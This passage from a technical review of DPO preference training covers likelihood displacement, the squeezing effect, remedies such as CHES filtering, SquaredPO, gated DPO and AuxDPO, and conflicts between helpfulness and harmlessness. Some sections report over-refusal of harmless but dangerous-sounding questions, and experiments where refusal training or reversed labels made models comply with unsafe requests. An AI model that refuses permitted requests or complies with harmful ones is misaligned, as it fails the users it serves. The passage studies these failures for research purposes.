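Another mechanism favours whichever answer is already most likely. Ren and Sutherland call it the squeezing effect, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reproduces it in a simple classifier, without a language model. A training step that lowers one option's score raises every other option's score in proportion to its current probability. The leading option therefore gets the largest increase. Options with little probability get almost none, so their probabilities fall when all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

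Suppose four answers have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one with a step of size 1. The new probabilities are 80.3%, 13.9%, 5.6% and 0.2%. The leading answer gained 10.3 percentage points, but only 0.8 came from the answer that training pushed down. The other 9.5 came from the two middle answers. This shift from the middle answers to the leading one is largest when the rejected answer is already very unlikely, and DPO keeps pushing such answers down.

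DPO also pushes up the chosen answer, which can offset the squeeze. If the chosen and rejected tokens compete at the same position, the effects of the two pushes on all other tokens cancel in this simple model. Once two long answers have diverged, though, the downward push acts on contexts that occur only in the rejected answer, where no upward push directly offsets it.

Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia 410M, a small model, with DPO on the Helpful and Harmless data and measured how the log-probabilities of different answers changed. The log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 11.9, which means they became about 150,000 times less likely. It fell by 26.4 for the rejected answers and by 27.6 for unrelated answers, but rose by 5.9 for the model's own most likely output.

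Jian and colleagues state a theorem that probability moves mainly to the most likely answer whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely. That cannot be a general rule, because in the "No over Never" runs the most likely token at the start was typically "No" itself, and it lost probability to "Yes". Their own experiment supports the weaker claim that the most likely answer can gain probability without being trained on. They asked Qwen 2.5 0.5B for 11 × 12, sampled 500 replies, and trained it to prefer five correct replies to five wrong ones. The correct replies gained probability and the wrong ones lost it, but the reply that had been most likely before training also gained, although it was in neither set.

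### Refusal training that produced compliance

One-token answers are artificial, so Razin and colleagues also tested a realistic task, training a fairly safe model to refuse unsafe requests more often. They had the chat versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B each write two replies to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or not. They treated refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose the preferred reply when both were of the same kind. They then trained each model with DPO on its own replies.

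On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on held-out prompts. Refusals fell even though the data rewarded only refusing, whereas safety training often involves a trade-off between refusals and helpfulness.

The pairs explain much of this. The models were already fairly safe, so both replies were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Like "No over Never", such a pair teaches the model to prefer one refusal to another without specifying what should replace the rejected one. When Razin and colleagues trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and the pairs with two non-refusals, refusal rates fell in both cases.

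To find harmful pairs in advance, they derived a similarity score from their theory, the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. At each token of an answer the model produces an internal vector from which it predicts that token. Let H⁺ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen answer and H⁻ the sum over the rejected one. Then

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

This score has the same form as the gradient condition above: the overlap between the two answers' vectors minus the squared norm of the chosen answer's vector. A high score predicts that the chosen answer's probability will fall. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

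The CHES score predicted changes in the chosen answers' probability well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took sets of 512 from five points along the ranking, and trained on each set separately. The higher the score, the more the chosen answers' probability fell, without exception, and with the lowest scores it rose. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of their final internal vectors, did not predict these changes.

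The raw score partly measures length. Nearly all the dot products between internal vectors are positive, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms and raises the score. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered the data with a version that corrects for length. Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest corrected scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept.

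### What the loss permits at its optimum

These mechanisms describe what happens during training. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) instead study the solutions training can reach. They prove that DPO's original reward problem, which applies a KL penalty to every possible answer, leads to exactly the same loss as a problem that applies the penalty only to answers in the dataset. A policy that minimises the loss may therefore have solved either problem.

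The policy that minimises the penalty depends on whether the penalty covers all answers or only those in the dataset. Let t be an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The answer contributes its reference probability times t log t to the penalty. This contribution is zero at t = 1, where nothing has changed, but it reaches its minimum, a negative value, at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. When the penalty covers all answers, lowering one answer's probability gives no net reduction, because the lost probability must go to other answers, which add to the penalty. When the penalty leaves out answers outside the dataset, the policy with the lowest penalty moves probability to them.

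The resulting lemma shows that, under the restricted penalty, every optimal policy gives each answer in the dataset, including the chosen one, at most 1/e of its reference probability. This assumes that, for each prompt, some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as any answer inside it. Pipano and colleagues consider the assumption mild, because a prompt usually has two answers in the dataset and countless others outside it. The assumption is less safe for questions with one short correct answer. If the best outside answer has a strictly higher reward, the limit is tighter. With β = 0.1 and a reward difference of 0.1, an answer keeps at most 14% of its reference probability.

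The lemma shows that the loss does not rule out a policy that gives little probability to either answer, but it does not account for the size of the fall in the Pythia answers. A fall to 1/e is a fall of 1 in log-probability, or about 2.5% per token for a 40-token answer, whereas the Pythia answers fell by 11.9. The lemma also describes the optimum of only one of the two problems. The ordinary DPO problem has the same loss, but its optimum can make the chosen answer more likely.

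Pipano and colleagues' remedy, SquaredPO, replaces t log t with ½(log t)². This moves the lowest point of the penalty to t = 1, so lowering an answer's probability below its reference value no longer reduces the penalty. Each answer then contributes (log t)/t to the margin in the loss, instead of the log t it contributes in DPO. A rejected answer whose log-probability has fallen by 2 adds 14.8 to the margin instead of 2, so a much smaller fall achieves the same loss. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 2, the margin shrinks by 14.8.

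The formula also discourages large rises in an answer's probability, because (log t)/t never exceeds 0.37 and starts to shrink once the answer is 2.7 times as likely as before. SquaredPO therefore does more to keep the chosen answer near its starting probability than to raise it. Having the lowest point at t = 1 or above is necessary for preventing displacement, but Pipano and colleagues did not prove that it is sufficient.

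They compared the methods by training Llama 3 8B Instruct for four epochs on Reddit posts with preferred and dispreferred summaries. GPT-4 then judged each trained model's summaries of 512 new posts against the original model's. One of the methods was χPO, a DPO variant whose penalty is lowest at t = 0.57.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
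| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

After four epochs, the DPO model lost to the model it started from in almost two-thirds of comparisons. The order of the three methods matches the theory. But SquaredPO's win rate never rose more than a point above 50%, so in this test it prevented damage without producing much improvement. After one epoch, the methods were also nearly equal on chat benchmarks, with DPO slightly ahead. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and did not tune SquaredPO, which may have hurt its results.

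Displacement can also persist through training. In their runs, 99.6% of the chosen answers that lost probability in DPO's first epoch lost more in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. In a second test, with a much smaller Qwen model and the UltraFeedback dataset, the figures were 35.6% for DPO and 1.6% for SquaredPO, so displacement under DPO was almost always persistent only in the first setting.

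### When a fall does harm

Some fall in the chosen answers' probability may be unavoidable, and even necessary for improvement, as Rafailov and colleagues suggested in their 2024 study of over-optimisation. The argument rests on a simple identity. For answers sampled from the reference model,

average of [log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)] = −KL(π₀ ‖ π),

and a KL divergence is never negative. So if the policy changes at all, the answers that the reference model typically writes become less likely on average. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers before DPO. If it has learned to write answers like those, the chosen answers count as typical, and their average log-probability has to fall however good the new policy is.

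Another reason the size of the fall is a poor guide to harm is that a single token can account for much of it while the rest of the answer stays about as likely as before. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and recorded how much each token's log-probability changed. Most changes lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the largest fall in an answer was typically about 10. They think these concentrated falls explain why DPO can improve a model's writing even as the chosen answers lose probability.

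That is reasonable for general chat, but less reassuring for safety. A refusal and a harmful reply can diverge in the first few words, and if the outlier is one of those words, a change at that one position alters the whole answer. Im and colleagues did not test refusals, so their finding is compatible with the collapse in refusal rates that Razin and colleagues reported.

Displacement also varies greatly between models. On the Helpful and Harmless data, Mouiche and Bahi found a fall of 11.9 for Pythia 410M, 6.2 for Qwen 1.5 7B and 0.06 for LLaMA 7B. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA's chosen answers became slightly more likely. Razin and colleagues say that displacement may often be benign in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record.

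In the harmful cases, probability that left the pair tended to go to worse answers. In the refusal experiment, for example, most pairs contained two answers with the quality that the developers wanted, and the likely alternatives lacked it. If a pair contrasts a good answer with a bad one, and many other good answers are available, the same fall in probability may do no harm. Training length also matters. In the Reddit test, probability was already falling after one epoch, when DPO was still slightly ahead of its starting point, and the damage came later. This doesn't prove that displacement caused the damage, because SquaredPO changes every part of the update.

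### Holding up the chosen answer

The most direct remedy is to forbid the fall. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen answer is less likely than under the reference model:

−log σ(β[Δ − λ · max(0, log π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁺|x))]).

In the example pair, the chosen answer fell from −40 to −45 while the margin rose to 3. With λ = 1, the penalty is 5 and the bracket becomes −2. The loss is then 0.798, higher than the 0.693 at the start of training. In the alternative outcome, the chosen answer rose to −39 and the rejected one fell to −40, so there is no penalty and the loss stays at 0.554.

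A simpler method adds a likelihood term, −λ log π(y⁺|x), to the DPO loss, so that the model learns to imitate the chosen answer as well as prefer it. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, the added term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering by CHES raised the refusal rate more.

Both methods do poorly when the aim is better writing. Im and colleagues compared them with plain DPO and with their own method, N-DPO, after one epoch of training on UltraFeedback. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and, in brackets, the average change on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

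| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% (−2.8) | 21.7% (−3.2) | 9.0% (−1.6) |
| DPO with likelihood term | 20.1% (+3.9) | 4.1% (+0.5) | 2.7% (−4.9) |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% (+0.8) | 15.9% (+1.4) | 4.4% (+1.3) |
| N-DPO | 25.5% (−1.0) | 25.0% (+3.0) | 9.9% (+0.7) |

DPO-Positive left two of the models writing about as well as before training and made Llama worse. It protected their knowledge and reasoning, which plain DPO damaged in all three. The likelihood term had erratic effects, and Llama's drop to 4.1% suggests that the chosen answers in UltraFeedback were worse examples to imitate than Llama's own writing. These comparisons come from the developers of a rival method, and better tuning might improve the methods that did poorly. The results still agree with a finding by Shi and colleagues (2024)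 that a higher probability for the chosen answer does not necessarily mean better output.

N-DPO converts each answer's probability to a per-token average, adds the two averages, and penalises any change in the sum from its value under the reference model. The chosen answer can still lose a little probability, but the pair together cannot lose much to answers not used in training. Because unlikely tokens have the largest gradients, the penalty acts mostly on outliers. In the Llama runs, it greatly reduced the extreme falls in token probability and had little effect on the distribution of ordinary changes.

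Gating instead changes the rejected answer's part of the margin. Mouiche and Bahi multiply that part by a gate between 0 and 1, which closes as the rejected answer becomes very unlikely. In one version the gate is σ(50(s − 0.1)), where s is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities. At s = 0.37 the gate is fully open, and at s = 0.05 it lets through about 8% of the push. Training therefore largely stops pushing down answers that the model would hardly ever write, which is where squeezing is worst. The results for Pythia 410M, given as changes in log-probability, include several competing methods.

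| Method | Growth of the gap | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Extended supervised stage, then DPO | 8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Ren and Sutherland's remedy, extending the supervised stage, did not help the chosen answers here. Cal-DPO, which pulls the answers' implicit rewards towards fixed targets, did almost as well as gating. A smaller gap alone does not explain the improvement, since extending the supervised stage led to a similar gap and the chosen answers still fell by 12.2. A DPO run stopped at a gap of 8.5 would still be a useful comparison.

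The evidence that gating improves written answers is limited. GPT-4 and a newer judge, GPT-5.4, preferred the gated models in all 32 comparisons, with win rates of 52% to 69%, but every comparison used the same 30 prompts. Huang and colleagues use a related method for image models. They shrink the rejected answer's term once the gap between the two answers reaches a target that grows with their length. They report that this stopped the decline of the chosen answers and generally beat other methods on tests for invented details.

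### Whether to discard similar pairs

Razin and colleagues' filter suggests that developers should discard pairs with similar responses. Two later studies argue for keeping hard pairs and training on them differently. The two studies define "hard" in different ways, and neither uses CHES.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, call a pair hard when its two answers have nearly equal quality ratings. They first confirmed that hard pairs work poorly for DPO by training Llama 3 8B separately on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three difficulty levels. The model wrote best after training on the easy pairs and worst after training on the hard ones. Their method, MixDPO, applies DPO to the easier pairs and then supervised training to the chosen answers from the 7,387 hardest pairs.

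MixDPO raised Llama's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO and 8.9% for SelectiveDPO, which discards difficult pairs. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of demanding user requests, MixDPO scored 16.6%, below DPO's 20.4%. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 also depended on treating few pairs as hard. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold so that about half the data went to supervised training, the win rate fell to 3.8%, about where the model had started.

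In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a hard pair as one whose answers have log-probabilities within 3 of each other under the reference model. For these pairs, their method, ComPO, tries well over a thousand small random changes to the model's output layer instead of using the gradient of a preference loss. It checks which changes make the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Changes that cause displacement fail this check by definition, because they make the chosen answers less likely. ComPO then moves the weights in a direction that combines the results. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

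| Model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without hard pairs | The same, then ComPO on 100 hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 9.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 24.1% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 4.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 32.9% | 35.8% |

Discarding the hard pairs made almost no difference, and reusing them helped every model on this measure. On Arena-Hard, however, the instruction-tuned Mistral fell from 14.4% with DPO to 10.5% with ComPO, while the other three models stayed level or gained slightly. In a further test with more random changes per step, Chen, Chen and colleagues applied ComPO to a Mistral model already trained with DPO on all pairs. It reached 27.0%, against 27.1% when they had left the hard pairs out of DPO, so the pairs classed as hard by this definition had done little harm.

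None of this refutes the case for filtering by CHES, because two answers with equal ratings or probabilities can still differ completely in content, and both later studies judged general chat instead of refusals. For safety data, where a pair of refusals can teach a model to comply, Razin and colleagues' results are the only direct evidence here. They favour removing such pairs or replacing them with pairs that contrast a refusal with a harmful reply. For general chat, little evidence supports discarding pairs whose ratings or probabilities are close.

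## How training on some pairs worsens the ordering of others

Because all preference pairs share one set of parameters, a small step on pair i also changes the margin of pair j, by about

η · βσ(−βΔᵢ) · (∇Δᵢ · ∇Δⱼ),

where η is the step size, βσ(−βΔᵢ) is the gradient weight of pair i, and ∇Δ is the direction in which a pair's margin grows fastest. If the dot product of the two directions is positive, training on pair i also widens the gap in pair j. If it is negative, every step on pair i narrows it.

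A pair in the training data is partly protected, because its weight rises when training on other pairs pushes its margin below zero. But that weight can at most double from its starting value, so three pairs at a margin of zero with equally strong gradients in the opposite direction are enough to outweigh it. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues saw some correctly ranked training pairs become misranked. Pairs outside the training data, such as helpfulness pairs when a model trains only on harmlessness, have no such protection.

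### Three answers and one parameter

Even when the data cover every comparison, a model with too little flexibility cannot satisfy them all. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee demonstrate this with three possible answers, whose true rewards are 2 (best), 1 (middle) and 0 (worst). The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities in the proportions

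best : middle : worst = e^−θ : e^θ : 1.

Training starts at θ = 0, where each answer has a probability of one third. Raising θ favours the middle answer over the best one, and lowering it does the reverse. The worst answer always lies between them, so no value of θ gives the true order, and training can at most put the best answer first.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer the best answer to the middle one 73% of the time, the middle to the worst 73%, and the best to the worst 88%. The two comparisons that involve the best answer pull θ down, and the comparison of middle with worst pulls it up. Suppose the dataset has 50 comparisons of middle with worst and 5 of each other kind. With β = 1, which reproduces the published results, the pulls balance at θ = 0.40. At that point, the 50 comparisons pull up with a strength of 6.6, and the two sets of 5 pull down with strengths of 4.2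 and 2.4.

| Comparison counts | Method | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 5, 5 and 50 | DPO | 21% | 47% | 32% | 0.90 |
| 5, 5 and 50 | IPO and DPO-Positive | 30% | 37% | 33% | 0.97 |
| 5, 5 and 50 | AuxDPO | 51% | 19% | 30% | 1.20 |
| 10 each | DPO | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |
| 10 each | IPO | 37% | 30% | 33% | 1.03 |
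| 10 each | AuxDPO | 51% | 19% | 30% | 1.20 |

With lopsided counts, DPO, IPO and DPO-Positive all ranked the best answer last and lowered the average reward. IPO and DPO-Positive did less harm only because they moved θ less in the same wrong direction. With equal counts, DPO and IPO ranked the best answer first but still ranked the worst answer above the middle one. The equal-count test did not include DPO-Positive.

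The analysis uses the true preference rates, so label noise doesn't cause the problem, and collecting more labels in the same proportions would change nothing. Gopalan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Each policy implies a set of rewards, and DPO selects the policy whose implied preferences are closest to the true ones, with each comparison weighted by its count. If some available policy implies the true rewards, the counts don't matter. Otherwise, comparisons that are frequent or easy to satisfy have the most influence on which policy DPO selects. In the example, each comparison of best with middle has extra influence because a change in θ changes the reward gap between them twice as fast as it changes the other gaps.

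### How AuxDPO works

AuxDPO, the remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds an adjustable number δ for each answer in each pair. The loss becomes

−log σ(βΔ + δ⁺ − δ⁻).

Training can now fit some preferences by changing δ instead of the policy. Without a restriction, δ could fit everything and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only values of δ that would not change the result of reinforcement learning if they were added to the true rewards. For small policy changes, this means the average of δ · ∇log π₀(y|x) over the reference model's answers must be zero.

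In the three-answer example, the restriction requires the best and middle answers to have the same δ. The true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 are then exactly the sum of 0.5, −0.5 and 0 from setting θ to −0.5, and 1.5, 1.5 and 0 from δ. Because δ accounts for the middle answer beating the worst, θ is needed only to separate the best answer from the middle one. This split fits every comparison perfectly, so the comparison counts no longer matter, and AuxDPO reached θ = −0.5 in both tests. The worst answer is still more likely than the middle one, although Gopalan and colleagues say that AuxDPO keeps the correct ordering. Any policy in this family that puts the best answer first must also rank the worst answer above the middle one.

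The guarantee is approximate and holds only when β is large enough to keep the policy near the reference model. For large models, the researchers replaced the exact restriction with a penalty on each batch. The method also needs more memory than DPO. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it reserved about 81 GiB on most of the processors, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 32.6% after DPO-Positive and 39.3% after AuxDPO. DPO helped in some subjects and hurt in others, raising accuracy from 10.2% to 17.8% in engineering but lowering it from 38.1% to 32.6% in history and from 27.3% to 23.6% in law. AuxDPO raised accuracy in all ten subjects for which they gave separate results.

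It is less certain that limited flexibility caused DPO's losses here, since a model this large may be able to fit nearly all its training pairs. Limited flexibility could still matter for the many answers outside the data. AuxDPO did clearly better than DPO when the researchers trained only the last layer or a small adapter, as the theory predicts, but it also did better when they trained the whole model.

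### Training for one quality and then another

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* gives the most direct evidence on opposing pairs. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs for one quality and then on pairs for another, for one epoch each with β = 0.3. They used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices, here with about 1% as many parameters as the model. They ran both orders on four datasets and tested both qualities on held-out pairs after each stage.

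The main measure is reward accuracy relative to the original model. The original model scores 50% on this measure because every pair is a tie. After training only on harmlessness pairs from the Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF), the model scored 38.1% on helpfulness pairs. After training only on helpfulness pairs, it scored 41.1% on harmlessness pairs.

Both figures measure how the gap within each pair changed, not whether the model ranks the pair correctly. A pair whose gap shrinks from 20 to 15 counts as worse even though the model still ranks it correctly, so a score of 38.1% does not mean that the model misranks 62% of the helpfulness pairs.

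| Dataset and training order | First quality: after stage 1 → after stage 2 | Second quality: after stage 1 → after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless then helpful | 67.0% → 61.4% | 38.1% → 57.8% |
| HH-RLHF, helpful then harmless | 66.1% → 55.4% | 41.1% → 59.7% |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity then coherence | 86.1% → 80.1% | 51.2% → 59.8% |
| HelpSteer2, coherence then verbosity | 66.0% → 57.0% | 45.3% → 83.9% |
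| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless then helpful | 95.6% → 95.9% | 51.4% → 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpful then harmless | 67.3% → 57.4% | 73.5% → 95.4% |
| UltraFeedback, instructions then honesty | 85.1% → 87.8% | 84.3% → 86.0% |
| UltraFeedback, honesty then instructions | 82.4% → 84.1% | 85.8% → 87.9% |

On HH-RLHF, the second stage brought the neglected quality above 50% but undid part of the first stage's gains. The average margin on harmlessness pairs, multiplied by β, fell by 24%, from 0.925 to 0.707. When helpfulness was trained first, its margin fell by 69%, from 0.731 to 0.228. On HelpSteer2, where annotators rated separate qualities of each answer, the margin fell by 22% for coherence and 7% for verbosity.

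The other two datasets show that such losses are not inevitable. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the model retained harmlessness after helpfulness training, and the average harmlessness margin grew from 14.1 to 16.9. Many of the dataset's harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe reply, which gives a strong training signal. On UltraFeedback, training for either instruction-following or honesty immediately raised the other to about 85%, and the second stage improved both.

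Training only on helpfulness lowered harmlessness to 41.1% on one safety dataset, HH-RLHF, but raised it to 73.5% on the other, PKU-SafeRLHF, where the answers preferred for helpfulness are mostly harmless too. So whether the two qualities conflict depends on the answers in the pairs, and is hard to predict from the names of the qualities alone.

The average margin can also rise while the margins on some pairs fall. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled from 0.622 to 1.230, but the share of pairs with margins above their starting values fell by ten percentage points. Large gains on some pairs must have outweighed losses on others.

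### Which pairs lose most

For each pair, Bhandari and colleagues also subtracted the rejected answer's average log-probability per token from the chosen answer's, without using the reference model. They sorted the pairs by this difference after the first stage and divided them into quartiles, from least to most confident. The table gives the average change during the second stage, for pairs that reward the first quality.

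| Training order | Lowest quartile | Second | Third | Highest quartile | Share of all pairs that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless then helpful | −0.025 | −0.024 | +0.005 | −0.009 | 47.5% |
| HH-RLHF, helpful then harmless | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 | 39.3% |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity then coherence | −0.011 | +0.005 | +0.016 | +0.083 | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer2, coherence then verbosity | +0.035 | +0.007 | −0.007 | −0.019 | 43.1% |
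| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless then helpful | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 | 71.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpful then harmless | +0.017 | 0.000 | +0.015 | +0.064 | 51.3% |
| UltraFeedback, instructions then honesty | +0.106 | +0.104 | +0.240 | +0.805 | 80.8% |
| UltraFeedback, honesty then instructions | +0.019 | +0.048 | +0.234 | +1.027 | 78.3% |

When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training, the log-probability gap in the most confident pairs shrank by 0.093 per token, or about 3.7 for two 40-token answers. These pairs may still be ordered correctly, since they start with the widest gaps. On UltraFeedback, by contrast, the gap widened most in the most confident pairs.

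Sorting pairs into quartiles can create part of this pattern by itself. Some pairs are in the highest quartile because the first stage happened to favour them, and further training is likely to reduce that accidental advantage. The HelpSteer2 run that trained coherence first looks much like this, with gains at the bottom and losses at the top. But sorting alone would not lower the average over all pairs, so it cannot explain the overall decline in helpfulness on HH-RLHF.

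The result also depends on the measure. Harmlessness training on PKU-SafeRLHF reduced helpfulness on the main measure, but slightly more than half of the helpfulness pairs improved on the per-token measure.

### Whether the gradients are opposed

Bhandari and colleagues found little sign that the two qualities pull the parameters in opposite directions, which would be the obvious explanation for these losses. During the second stage, they compared the current gradient with the gradient for the earlier quality on a fixed batch of pairs. The cosine between two gradients is −1 if they are exactly opposed, 0 if at right angles and 1 if aligned. Across the eight runs, the average cosine ranged from −0.007 to +0.028, so the gradients were nearly at right angles. The adapter's total movement in the second stage was also nearly at right angles to the adapter that the first stage had produced.

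They concluded that direct opposition was probably not the main cause. Other possible causes include indirect drift in the parameters, a difference in strength between the two training signals, and the absence of the earlier pairs from the second stage.

The UltraFeedback results make this conclusion doubtful. Their second stage greatly widened the gaps from the first, yet the cosines were only +0.004 and −0.001. If a cosine near zero can accompany a large improvement, it can presumably accompany large damage too. Small overlaps can add up over the 281 steps of an HH-RLHF stage. With 84 million parameters, even two batches for the same quality might have a low cosine, so comparing them would provide a useful baseline. An average over a batch can also hide pairs with opposed gradients. And the low scores of 38.1% and 41.1% arose in the first stage, when the researchers did not measure the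 gradients.

Opposition does appear in a related setting. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied why safety training makes models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. They used supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs, but they analysed a similar quantity, the gap between the log-probabilities of a refusal and a helpful reply to the same harmless question.

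In Llama 2 7B Chat, the gradients from harmful prompts were very similar. They also aligned better with the gradient for refusing the harmless question than with the gradient for answering it. A training step on harmful prompts therefore tends to make refusal more likely, relative to answering, on the harmless question too.

Their remedy finds the ten main directions of the harmful-prompt gradients and removes them from the updates for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. On a hard set of harmless prompts, the model complied with 66.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 72.0% with this change, while one of its safety scores fell from 96% to 95%. The remedy does not change the harmful-prompt updates, so its success does not directly confirm the explanation.

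The two studies may well be compatible. In HH-RLHF, fewer than 1% of prompts appear in both the helpfulness and the harmlessness data. Harmful questions and their harmless look-alikes share much of their wording but need opposite kinds of reply, which makes strong opposition more likely between them.

### Majority and minority preferences

Pairs oppose each other most directly when people disagree about the same two answers. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, built a dataset of such disagreements from international opinion surveys. They matched the chosen answers to the distribution of opinions in a given country and drew the rejected answers at random from the other opinions. They then trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia 2.8B on this dataset with DPO. Margins rose on test pairs that favoured the most common opinion, but on pairs that favoured the least common one,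 they were negative and kept falling as training continued.

Minimising the DPO loss produces this decline. On one question, about the European Union's response to climate change, 56% of respondents said it had done a "somewhat good job" and 8% a "very bad job". In pairs that compare these two opinions, the common one is preferred about seven times as often. With β = 0.1, the formula for the optimal margin gives 10 · log 7, or 19.5, in favour of the common opinion. A pair that favours the rare opinion has the same two answers with the labels reversed, so its optimal margin is −19.5.

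A margin of 19.5 multiplies the odds between the two answers by 7¹⁰, or about 280 million. A model that expressed the rare opinion 8% of the time before training would almost never express it at the optimum. That is appropriate if the aim is to give the most popular answer, but not if the model should represent the range of opinion.

Actual training stopped far short of this. Yao and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions, to measure how far the model's opinions were from the survey's. For Pythia on the American data, the distance was 0.122 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.352 after DPO, and most of the increase came early in training.

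Their alternative, GDPO, has the model state an opinion first and then write an answer that expresses it. One part of the loss matches the stated opinions to the survey, and another applies DPO to the answers given each opinion. The pairs no longer conflict because each preference has its own context. Margins rose for both common and rare opinions, and the distance fell to 0.068. The method needs data that identify the opinion behind each answer, which most preference datasets lack.

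A similar conflict arises when one person judges answers by several criteria. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, point out that if helpfulness and safety rank answers differently, no single score can reproduce both rankings. They instead train on an adjustable mixture of the criteria.

### Opposing qualities and the amount of training

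Few experiments both vary the amount of preference training and measure its effect on an opposing quality. Bhandari and colleagues trained for one epoch throughout, so their results do not show whether longer training would have done more damage.

The clearest evidence on training strength comes from *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026). The researchers trained models to counsel clients who were reluctant to change a habit. A good counsellor respects the client's autonomy but keeps the goal in view. They used three epochs of DPO to discourage confrontational replies. A judge model then compared the trained model's replies with the original model's, so a 50% win rate means no change.

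| Model | Better at keeping to the goal | Better at respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 55% |

All three models became worse at keeping to the goal, and Qwen2.5 gained almost nothing in return. Lowering β for Qwen3 from 0.5 to 0.05, which let the model move further from the reference model, reduced its score for keeping to the goal from 40% to 26% and raised its score for autonomy from 61% to 73%. The results at lower β come from single runs and concern written replies rather than the ordering of pairs.

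Respecting autonomy did not require this loss. Without any training, an instruction in the prompt raised the autonomy score to 81%. The score for keeping to the goal was 45%, statistically indistinguishable from no change.

Evidence on training length is mixed. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports that when researchers reversed the labels on harmlessness pairs, compliance with harmful requests rose steadily with more DPO steps, then levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000. But the reversed pairs directly rewarded that compliance, so reversing the helpfulness labels is a better test of side effects. It raised harmful compliance only slightly, from 11.2% to 15.3%, with no clear relation to training length.

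Longer safety training can reduce unnecessary refusals. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) found that the over-refusal rate did not rise with longer training and often fell, although general abilities declined. In *MCP Safety Training* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model learned to refuse attacks early in a 90-epoch DPO run and improved little after that. The results cover refusals of attacks, so they don't show how the extra epochs affected the model's responses to harmless requests.

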